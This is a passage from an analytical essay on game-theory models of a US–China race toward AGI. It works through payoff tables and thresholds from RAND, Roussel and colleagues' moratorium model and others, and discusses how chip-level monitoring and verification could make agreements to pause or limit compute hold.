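| Both accelerate (P) | 6 − c | 5 | 3 |

When c = 1, a country whose rival stays at baseline gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by staying at baseline too. If the rival accelerates, the country gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by staying at baseline. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both stayed at baseline. When c = 3, a country that accelerates alone gets only 5, so neither would accelerate if the other stayed at baseline.

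Since x cannot be below zero, a head start is worth at most (A − B)/2, which is 4 here. If c is above 4, the game is a stag hunt no matter how much faster the accelerated path is.

### Why mutual acceleration stays stable

A larger disaster never removes the bad equilibrium, in which both countries accelerate. If China accelerates, both countries lose c whatever the United States does. The United States gets 6 − c by accelerating too and 4 − c by holding back, so accelerating is better by 2 for any value of c. This corresponds to k = 0 in the compute-limit example, where one country's restraint adds no safety unless the other also holds back.

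*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result in a different model of the AGI race and contrasts it with a nuclear standoff. A state considering a nuclear first strike has to weigh the retaliation it would suffer if the strike failed. If a strike has an 80 per cent chance of success and retaliation would do 100 units of damage, the prize must be worth more than 25 units to justify it (ignoring the cost of the strike itself). If retaliation would do 200 units of damage, the prize must be worth more than 50. In the AGI race, waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, because the rival will go ahead anyway, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect a state's decision.

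In RAND's model, c still affects how much trust restraint requires. By the formula for a stag hunt, the United States should hold back if it thinks the probability that China will do so is at least

(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

This is 95 per cent when c is 2.1, two thirds when c is 3 and one fifth when c is 10. Two governments that both expect an enormous disaster could still race, but only if each were nearly certain that the other would.

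The result depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limits. Suppose instead that the danger lowers each country's payoff by 1 if one country accelerates and by 4 if both do. The payoffs R, S, T and P are then 6, 3, 7 and 2, and the game is chicken. If the reductions are 3 and 6, the payoffs are 6, 1, 5 and 0, and holding back is dominant. In general, mutual acceleration stops being stable once the second country's acceleration lowers payoffs by more than a head start is worth. Abraham and colleagues find chicken possible only under conditions they consider unrealistic, such as a negative c, because they keep c the same whether one country accelerates or both do.

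The race can also stop being stable if each side can respond to the other. In Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far the more advanced of two firms is ahead of safety research. If one firm pauses, its rival soon takes the lead, and the rival's own speed then determines the danger. If the danger is high enough, the rival has reason to pause too, and racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

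### When AGI may take many rounds to arrive

Governments revise their policies, and progress in AI has value before anyone reaches AGI. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version with repeated rounds. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p, in which case both countries collect an interim return and choose again. If AGI does arrive, they get the payoffs from the one-round version and the game ends.

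| Interim returns | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| US: baseline | C, C | E, F |
| US: accelerated | F, E | D, D |

Suppose first that each country picks a speed and keeps to it. On average there are p/(1 − p) rounds before AGI arrives, or nine if p is 0.9. A country's total is its payoff from the single choice plus that many interim returns. A mutual baseline is stable if

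((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With the same numbers and c = 1, the head start has a net value of 1. Restraint is then stable if C exceeds F by more than 0.11 when p is 0.9, or by more than 1 when p is 0.5.

Abraham and colleagues include a high p among the conditions that make cooperation easier, because interim returns then count for more, but this is true only if C is larger than F. A country that released new AI products before its rival might well earn more in the meantime, and a long wait would then discourage restraint. With c = 3, the single choice is a stag hunt, but if accelerating alone earned an extra 0.12 per round, a country would do better to accelerate at p = 0.9, even against a baseline rival.

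Countries that can observe each other's past choices can also punish. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both stay on the baseline path until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate until AGI arrives. Slightly rearranged, the condition for restraint to hold is

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left-hand side is what a violator loses when restraint breaks down permanently, and the right-hand side is what it gains in the round when it breaks the agreement. If all interim returns are equal, the condition simplifies to c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

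A country that breaks the agreement gets a head start for only one round, and the head start matters only if AGI arrives in that round. With c = 1 and p = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 6. Breaking it gives a 10 per cent chance of a payoff of 7 and a 90 per cent chance of mutual acceleration, which is worth 5, for an average of 5.2. The agreement can therefore hold even though the same payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma when the countries choose only once. The threat to punish is credible because accelerating is the best reply to a country that accelerates.

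If p is 0.4, breaking the agreement is worth 6.2 on average and the agreement fails. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 model by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, verification similarly becomes less effective as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to punish a violator. Restraint would also fail if the countries knew in advance which round was the last. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would both accelerate in that round regardless of what had happened before, so neither could threaten to punish a violation in the round before it. The same reasoning would then rule out cooperation in every earlier round.

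When the expected wait is very long, the condition reduces to C being larger than D. Abraham and colleagues treat this as the favourable case, but it is an empirical question whether two cautious countries would earn more from AI each year than two hurried ones. If each country earned just 0.1 more per round when both accelerated, the agreement in the example with c = 1 and p = 0.9 would fail, even if the violator gained nothing extra in the round when it broke the agreement.

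The model also gives p the same value at both speeds, so accelerating changes who gets AGI first but not when it arrives. If accelerating brought AGI closer, breaking the agreement would be more tempting, because AGI would be more likely to arrive during the head start.

### If the two countries differ

Abraham and colleagues note that countries may have different payoffs, and that one might be better at pushing the risks onto others. They mention evidence that the United States may focus more on building the most advanced models and China more on spreading them through its economy. A country that expects to gain mainly by adopting AGI has a B close to its A. If China's B is 8 instead of 2, a head start is worth only 0.5 to it.

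Suppose c is 1 for China and the American payoffs don't change. China would now hold back if the United States did. But accelerating is still the dominant strategy for the United States, so China's best reply is to accelerate too. Holding back is stable for both countries only if, for each of them, c exceeds the value of a head start.

The same is true if the countries have the same payoffs but disagree about the danger, a case Abraham and colleagues exclude by assuming shared perceptions. If China puts c at 3 and the United States puts it at 1, both accelerate. In the compute-limit example, with k = 4, a government with a weight of 0.6 on safety would limit compute unilaterally. In RAND's model, by contrast, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate, however concerned it is about the danger.

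Accounting for two of the other limits would favour restraint. Coming second might be better than coming first if the follower can learn from the leader's efforts. Hurried development might also cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slows the country down, which could push x above 0.5. Either change alone makes the value of a head start negative, so the baseline path is dominant. Abraham and colleagues also leave out private information, sequential decisions, and additional players such as other states and the companies.

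### Root's sequence of games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper published in June, models the United States and China in a series of games, adding one factor at a time. The first is a single-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

Other writers have proposed that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, have outlined how the United States and China might sustain cooperation by threatening each other's data centres. In Root's first game, however, the outcome is actual sabotage. Another RAND essay, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

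Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that could come with AGI breakthroughs, followed by repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Abraham and colleagues, however, find that repetition can sustain restraint. The two results are compatible because repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. In the RAND model of 2025, repetition does not help if a country gains enough by moving alone before AGI arrives (a large F), and a new weapon could bring such a gain.

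The last game includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the proliferation of dangerous systems. Root finds that these risks could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint also requires a shared danger when the countries choose only once. If c were zero, a head start of any positive value would make a country leave a mutual baseline. In the repeated version, high enough interim returns from the baseline path could sustain restraint even without a shared danger.

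### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem

Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma, and Abraham and colleagues put one in their title, although their algebra also allows a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt from the start, because the problem is trust. They were answering calls for the United States to win such a race. In 2024, for example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. That same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against a treaty on the grounds that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, so the temptation to break out of any agreement would be too great. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the passage.

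The dispute is over whether a country gets a larger payoff from racing while its rival holds back (T) or from mutual restraint (R). Aschenbrenner's argument requires T to be larger. Katzke and Futerman assume that R is larger. In the RAND model, either can be larger, depending on c.

Katzke and Futerman defend their ranking by starting from their opponents' premise that AGI would give a country a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage would require a sudden leap in capability and a way to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival that saw such a project coming might attack data centres and chip plants before it was finished. The rival might hold back if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or still expected to win, but the country building AGI could not count on any of these. A sudden leap would also leave little time to develop ways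 to control the system, and a system able to defeat any army would threaten its makers if they lost control of it.

In RAND's terms, Katzke and Futerman are arguing that A − B and c rise together. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two are independent and list that assumption as another limitation of their model. If c is always some fraction m of A − B, the condition for a stag hunt is m > 0.5 − x. With x at 0.25, the shared cost has to be more than a quarter of the prize, however large the prize is. In that case, higher stakes would not by themselves turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma. But this does not show that m is large enough for a stag hunt, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

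The RAND researchers also assume that states care above all about survival and would race only to stop a rival from winning. Such a state has nothing to gain by racing against a rival that has reliably given up, so even a small risk is a reason to hold back. This assumption may be too generous. The researchers quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". A government that valued such superiority for its own sake might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint unless the risk was considerable.

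The domestic concentration of power that they fear would harm the winner, so it lowers A rather than raising c. They raise this concern mainly about the United States, where it could end liberal democracy. A government that has already concentrated power may worry about it much less.

Restraint also means different things in the two models. In RAND's model, one of the countries gets AGI even if both stay on the baseline path, so each has a 50 per cent chance of coming second. Accelerating alone cuts that chance to 25 per cent in the example, which would tempt even a country that wanted only to avoid defeat. In Katzke and Futerman's model, cooperation means that neither state builds superintelligence, so neither fears coming second as long as each trusts the other. Roussel and colleagues model a moratorium of this kind.

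Katzke and Futerman's claim is also limited to a different technology, superintelligence. They accept that a country might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if it didn't develop it first. A head start would then be worth little, B would be close to A, and a small c would be enough to make the game a stag hunt.

The present race can't show whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both games. Reassurance can be enough to end the race in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma a government sure of its rival's restraint would still accelerate, so the payoffs have to change first. In the RAND example with c = 1, an arrangement that guaranteed the second country 7 instead of 2 would reduce the value of a head start from 2 to 0.75. It would then be stable for both countries to keep to the baseline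 pace, even if neither had become more worried about AGI.

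## A 2026 model of a moratorium on superintelligence

In RAND's model, mutual acceleration stays stable however large the shared disaster is. Roussel and colleagues reach a different result in a model from May 2026. If losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough, each state does best to pause even when its rival races. They were answering critics who say that a moratorium is always against a state's own interest, such as the American Enterprise Institute, which argued that pausing would hand China an enormous advantage. (Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.)

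The model has a leading state and a lagging one. Each either races or pauses, and five quantities determine the payoffs.

- Δ is the capability gap, the leader's combined advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 at parity.
- W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss, in which the rival wins and keeps control of its system, is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of losing control. A catastrophe gives both states −C, whoever caused it.
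- σ is technological uncertainty. The smaller it is, the more surely the more capable state wins.
- s is the safety level, the chance that a winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is about 2.718. If one state races while its rival pauses, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^b, where b is (1 − s)/σ. With σ at 0.2, b is 0.75 and the odds roughly double, so an even chance of winning becomes 68 per cent.

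A state's expected payoff, with s₁ for its own safety level and s₂ for its rival's, is

(chance of winning) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + (chance of losing) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, because the race ends when one state builds superintelligence.

### Four thresholds for the cost of losing control

Let v be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, v₊ its chance if it alone races, and v₋ its chance if it alone pauses.

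Suppose the rival pauses. By racing, the state raises its chance of winning from v to v₊, which is worth W(v₊ − v). But each win now has a 1 − s chance of turning from a gain of 1 into a loss of C, which costs v₊(1 − s)(1 + C). Pausing is the best reply if this cost is at least as large as the gain. Substituting for v₊ and solving for C gives

C ≥ W(1 − v)(1 − e^(−b))/(1 − s) − 1

Now suppose the rival races. By pausing, the state lowers its chance of winning from v to v₋, which costs sW(v − v₋), but it makes its remaining wins safe, which is worth v₋(1 − s)(1 + C). Pausing is the best reply if

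C ≥ sW(1 − v)(e^b − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

Each formula contains 1 − v, the chance of losing, and gives one threshold for the leader and one for the laggard. The laggard's thresholds are higher because it is more likely to lose and so has more to gain from cutting corners.

### Two equal rivals

At parity, the leader and the laggard have the same thresholds. The payoffs below are for σ = 0.2 and W = 1, which makes losing safely worth nothing.

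| Outcome for one state | Chance of winning | Payoff | C = 0.5 | C = 1.5 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Only the rival pauses (T) | 0.68 | 0.577 − 0.102C | 0.526 | 0.424 | 0.272 |
| Only this state pauses (S) | 0.32 | 0.321 − 0.102C | 0.270 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| Both race (P) | 0.50 | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.350 | 0.200 | −0.025 |

When C is below 0.76, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Between 0.76 and 2.16 it is a stag hunt. Above 2.16, pausing is dominant.

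A large enough C can end the race in this model because a state that pauses alone still has a 32 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins, there is no catastrophe. Pausing alone therefore cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 10. In terms of the compute-limit example, k is about 3.2, compared with 0 in RAND's model.

In the stag hunt, as C rises, a state needs less confidence that its rival will pause. When C is 1, it should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 70 per cent likely to pause. That threshold falls to 30 per cent when C is 1.5 and 6 per cent when C is 2.

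The thresholds are very sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.1 they rise to 1.59 and 8.86, because a state that races alone now raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, for the same 15 per cent risk. Roussel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible favours a pause. But one of the two states always wins in their formula, and σ represents how far luck, rather than capability or haste, decides which one. To represent doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, the formula would need a further outcome in which nobody does.

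### When one state is ahead

With σ still at 0.2 and a gap of 0.2, the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning if both race and a 56 per cent chance if it pauses alone. When C is 1, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because neither would gain by switching. Against a racing laggard, the leader gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.47 by racing. Against a paused leader, the laggard gets 0.31 by racing and 0.27 by pausing.

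This is the only equilibrium when C is between 0.70 and 1.57. Above 1.57 the laggard also pauses, but when C is below 3.63 it does so only because it expects the leader to pause.

| Gap Δ | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | – | above 2.16 |
| 0.1 | below 1.19 | 1.19 to 1.39 | – | above 1.39 |
| 0.2 | below 0.70 | – | 0.70 to 1.57 | above 1.57 |
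| 0.4 | – | – | below 2.10 | above 2.10 |

Roussel and colleagues say the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the states are level. Racing does remain stable up to a higher value of C at parity than at any other gap, but a mutual pause also becomes stable at a lower value. The range of C in which both outcomes are stable shrinks as the gap widens and disappears at a gap of about 0.12. Beyond that, the obstacle is persuading the laggard rather than a lack of trust, because the leader would pause anyway.

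Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" after their stable outcomes. In Safe Harmony both states pause, as in a harmony game. Trust is the stag hunt. In Preemption both states race. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma but also covers other cases. With a gap of 0.2 and C at 0.5, for instance, racing is dominant for the laggard, so the leader races too, though it would pause if the laggard did. Subversion, in which only the leader pauses, has no counterpart among the symmetric games. It resembles the compute-limit example in which one government puts a weight of 0.6 on safety and the other 0.3, except that here the two states may have the same values and differ only in their chances.

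### The earlier race model

The model builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project succeeds with probability s. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e now stands for the enmity between teams.

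If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n with n teams. Teams therefore choose s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1.5, the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. It rises to 70 per cent with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity.

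Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the example with a 25 per cent risk, the risk rises to 50 per cent if each team knows its own capability and to 52 per cent if each also knows the other's. For this reason, Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about who is ahead, which their model does not include, would help a moratorium. They also expect that more competing states would make a moratorium harder.

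In this older model, by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is worth 0, the same as a rival's success at maximum enmity. In the newer notation, their enmity is W and their C is fixed at 0. Two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.2 would then always race. Pausing becomes rational for such states when C is high enough. At σ = 0.2, a mutual pause is stable from C = 0.76. At σ = 0.1, it needs a C of 1.59, and any C above 1 means that the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the value of victory.

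The newer model also replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and a full pause. Roussel and colleagues say this is closer to how governments decide. One limitation they list is that the model leaves out a third option, developing superintelligence with more attention to safety. They suspect this option would be rational only under very specific conditions.

### Where the 15 per cent comes from

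Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent risk of racing from surveys of AI researchers. In the main survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in three ways. The median answers were 5 or 10 per cent, and the means were between 14 and 19 per cent. The 15 per cent figure is therefore close to the means, which a pessimistic minority pulls above the medians. Roussel and colleagues also cite a 31 per cent risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). That figure includes outcomes well short of catastrophe and comes from a questionnaire sent out in 2012 and 2013.

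A more basic problem is that these questions did not measure how much risk racing adds compared with pausing, which the model requires. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closer. Between May and June 2026, the institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 10 per cent if AI progressed rapidly and 2 per cent if it progressed slowly. The difference is 8 percentage points, but slow progress is not the same as a moratorium, and the definition of catastrophe excludes a loss of control that kills fewer people.

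At parity with σ = 0.2, lowering the risk of racing from 15 to 8 per cent changes the thresholds modestly, from 0.76 and 2.16 to 1.06 and 1.83. The change is modest only because 1 − s represents both the risk of racing and the speed gained by it, so a less dangerous race is also a slower one. If racing carried an 8 per cent risk but gave the same speed as before, the thresholds would be 2.30 and 5.42.

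The double role also has the odd consequence that a more dangerous race is harder to leave, since the thresholds are 0.29 and 3.06 at a risk of 30 per cent. The thresholds depend at least as much on how much speed a state gains by accepting a given risk as on the risk itself, and the surveys provide no evidence about that gain.

### A pause that costs nothing

If two equal states both pause, each gets a payoff of 0.5, because each still has an even chance of winning. The "moratorium" in the formula is therefore a perfectly safe contest that one side wins. Under a real ban, neither state would have superintelligence or its benefits while the ban lasted.

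Suppose the delay from a mutual pause lowers each state's payoff by 0.1, a tenth of the value of a safe win. With σ at 0.2, a mutual pause is stable only if C is at least 1.74, instead of 0.76. If the loss from delay exceeds 0.14, a zone of chicken replaces the stag hunt. With C at 0.5, a loss above 0.15 produces deadlock, which cannot arise in the published model because a mutual pause always gives a higher payoff than a mutual race.

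Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that delay would greatly harm people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. Launching it immediately would then give them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent. If waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay in his model is usually less than ten years, but it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. The calculation gives no weight to future generations, but even a much smaller benefit from earlier medicine or growth would move the thresholds.

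A pause is not perfectly safe either. Gan assumes a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe when both countries pause and 40 per cent when both advance. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the value of a pause depends on when it starts. A one-month pause early in the final stretch of development reduces the total risk. A pause that starts after about month 16 increases it, because the existing model is already dangerous to run and little future risk remains for new safety research to reduce.

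Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once. They expect that in a longer game, pausing would be rational until further safety gains became smaller than the gain from pre-empting the rival. This matters most for a leader pausing alone, which can keep its lead for only a limited time. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower that starts six months behind catches up with a halted leader after 12 months.

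They also acknowledge that the loser of the race might go on to build its own superintelligence. In Gan's simulations, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7 per cent risk of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger from both, but a 79 per cent risk if the second country carries on to the same point.

### Whose cost, and who knows it

C is a single number that both states share. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, justifies this by arguing that a superintelligence outside human control threatens the state that built it as much as the rival, whereas a missile harms mainly its target.

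Two governments that expect equal damage can still have different values of C, because C is measured against the value of a safe win. A government that cares more about supremacy has a lower C even if it expects the same catastrophe. At parity with σ = 0.2, a state with a C of 3 pauses whatever the other does, and a state with a C of 0.5 races whatever the other does, so the first pauses alone. If the first state's C is 1.5 instead, both race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also treats the damage as equal and leaves the case of unequal exposure for later research.

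The states must also know each other's C. With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 2 for both, the laggard pauses because it expects the leader to pause. If the laggard wrongly believed that the leader's C was below 0.70, it could no longer count on this, because a leader with a C that low would pause only if it expected the laggard to pause too. Mutual racing would then be as stable as a mutual pause, and the laggard might race. Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs about the cost and each state's domestic politics as extensions.

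They do argue that the perceived cost is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, another in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and open letters from researchers. They also cite government actions such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed, and the AI safety institutes that followed.

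The polls measure public worry, not how a government compares catastrophe with victory. They also can't separate a higher C from a higher probability of disaster, and the two have different effects in the model. The survey by Grace and colleagues doesn't show a clear rise either. The share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023, and answers about extinction hardly changed.

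Governments' actions are better evidence, but that evidence is mixed. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. Even according to the KU Leuven essay, investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

### How much winning is worth

The worked numbers use W = 1, the value least favourable to a moratorium. At parity with σ = 0.2, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the thresholds from 0.76 and 2.16 to 0.23 and 1.22. If W is below about 0.57, a mutual pause is stable even if C is 0, and below about 0.32 pausing is dominant.

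Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give reasons to expect a smaller advantage. (Dung also worked on the moratorium model.) The winner might be able to dominate only a rival many steps behind. Such a lead is hard to build, because catching up is often easier than advancing the frontier and AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. Like Katzke and Futerman, they add that a losing rival might attack data centres and that a sudden leap in capability would make loss of control more likely. They consider these points inconclusive, since better security, for example, could protect a lead.

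Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the argument with a payoff table. Mutual restraint gives each state 3, mutual racing gives each 1, and holding back alone gives 0. Racing alone starts at 4, but their doubts about a decisive advantage lower it to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, which is true only of strict dominance. A state gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. It would therefore have to be certain of its rival's restraint for holding back to be even as good as racing. They warn against reading much into the exact figures, and a slightly lower payoff for racing alone would make the game a stag hunt.

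## Whether an agreement holds after it is signed

In the moratorium model, each state chooses once between pausing and racing. A government that has signed a compute agreement can also break the limit in secret and hope to build a lead before the other side notices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out when a government would gain from doing this. The guarantees in the title would come from a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could prove to another country what work the chip had done, or block work that the agreement forbids.

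### When breaking the agreement pays

The model has two equal powers, and everything is measured against the value of keeping the agreement, which is 1 for each of them.

- U(W) is the value of winning an AI race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, through loss of control, war or misuse. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both, and so is losing the race.
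- P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins the race if it was the first to defect.

Once the other side detects a violation, it drops the limit too and an open race begins. The violator gains only if there is no catastrophe and it wins, so keeping the agreement is better when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable ceiling for U(W) and 0.1 a reasonable floor for P(doom). With those numbers, breaking the agreement is worth 1.35 × P(W|D), so the agreement holds as long as P(W|D), the first defector's chance of winning, is below 0.74.

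A violator's chance of winning the race depends on how soon the other side detects the violation. If detection is instant, neither side gets a head start, and the violator's chance is about one half. Suppose the chance is 0.55 if detection takes weeks and 0.8 if it takes a year. If both states break the agreement at the same time, each has an even chance.

| Outcome for one state | Payoff | Fast detection | Slow detection |
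|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply (R) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only this state defects (T) | 1.35 × P(W\|D) | 0.74 | 1.08 |
| Only the rival defects (S) | 1.35 × (1 − P(W\|D)) | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Both defect (P) | 1.35 × 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

With slow detection, the states face a prisoner's dilemma and the agreement fails. With fast detection, they face a stag hunt, and a state should comply if it thinks its rival is at least 21 per cent likely to comply. If P(W|D) is 0.7, the agreement is still stable, but only narrowly, and each state needs to be at least 83 per cent sure that the other will comply.

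Like the sanctions in the first section, faster detection therefore makes a lone violation less profitable. It also reduces the harm to the state that complied, whose payoff rises from 0.27 to 0.61.

Detection can lower a defector's chance of winning, P(W|D), but only to about one half. If U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 1, the agreement holds without any detection. If it is between 1 and 2, the agreement holds only if defection is detected quickly enough. Above 2, the agreement fails even with instant detection, because each state prefers an even chance of winning an open race to keeping the agreement. With P(doom) at 0.1, this deadlock begins when U(W) passes 2.2.

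So a lot depends on the figure of 1.5. Aarne and Petrie reach it as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a U(W) between 2 and 10, they estimate, and a state that cared little for anything beyond what it already holds would have one near 1. At a U(W) of 2, the highest tolerable P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to 0.56, which leaves almost no room for delay in detection. A P(doom) of one third would restore it to 0.75. (The paper also states that compliance is stable at any detection speed once P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). Its own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third rather than two thirds when U(W) is 1.5.)

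The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic and that correcting it would make defection more tempting. If a safe defeat is worth 0.3, for example, the limit on P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to 0.68.

The same inequality applies when a state decides whether to sign, except that a leader has better odds of winning the race. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would get 1.08 from racing, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. It would sign if it put P(doom) above one sixth, or if the laggard offered concessions that raised the agreement's value above 1.08.

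### What checks on chips can change

A security processor changes only the chance that a secret violation succeeds. It does not change how much a government values supremacy, U(W), or how likely it thinks catastrophe is, P(doom). This makes it attractive to governments that disagree about AI risk, since they don't have to persuade each other. But because the processor works only by making cheating harder, it has no effect if a government finds a way around the checks.

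Aarne and Petrie compare two designs. In the first, the chips only report what they are doing. Violations come to light quickly, so P(W|D) stays near one half. But both sides still own large amounts of physically unrestricted computing power, so if the agreement collapsed, the race could be very fast and dangerous, though by the formula a higher P(doom) would itself deter defection. In the second design, the chips block forbidden work. If one state found a software flaw that let it unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, it could violate the agreement with a much larger head start than under the first design. The design that seems safer could therefore produce the less stable agreement.

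Tampering with the hardware one device at a time would be slower. Inspectors could also catch it at the factory by taking apart a random sample of devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

None of this helps with chips that the inspectors don't know about. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent, because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. A site with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or a supermarket from above, and 100 fit in a shipping container. If the owner tries to hide the site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 could go undetected. The draft treaty on superintelligence would start monitoring at 16 H100s. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis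 of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

A small hidden site gives a small head start, so for now it may not raise P(W|D) by much. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so if the inspectors' methods stay the same, the advantage from a site they cannot find will grow every year.

### Less and less time to respond

Gan finds a second reason why an agreement might weaken over time. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it both pause but keep buying chips. If the follower secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause, it takes 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. If it waits a year before restarting, it takes 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7 months. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but the leader has less and less time to notice and respond.

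Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks the pause without being caught in time, 1 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If a country is caught in time, the result is an open race. When the chance of being caught in time is d, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2d, which falls below 2.5 once d exceeds 0.32. A one-in-three chance of being caught is therefore enough to deter cheating, but it would give the other country little protection if deterrence failed, because about two thirds of secret advances would succeed.

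As the response time shrinks, inspectors have to spend more to keep d at 0.32. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause. In the example, the cost exceeds the gain once the response time falls below 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of the pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
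| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
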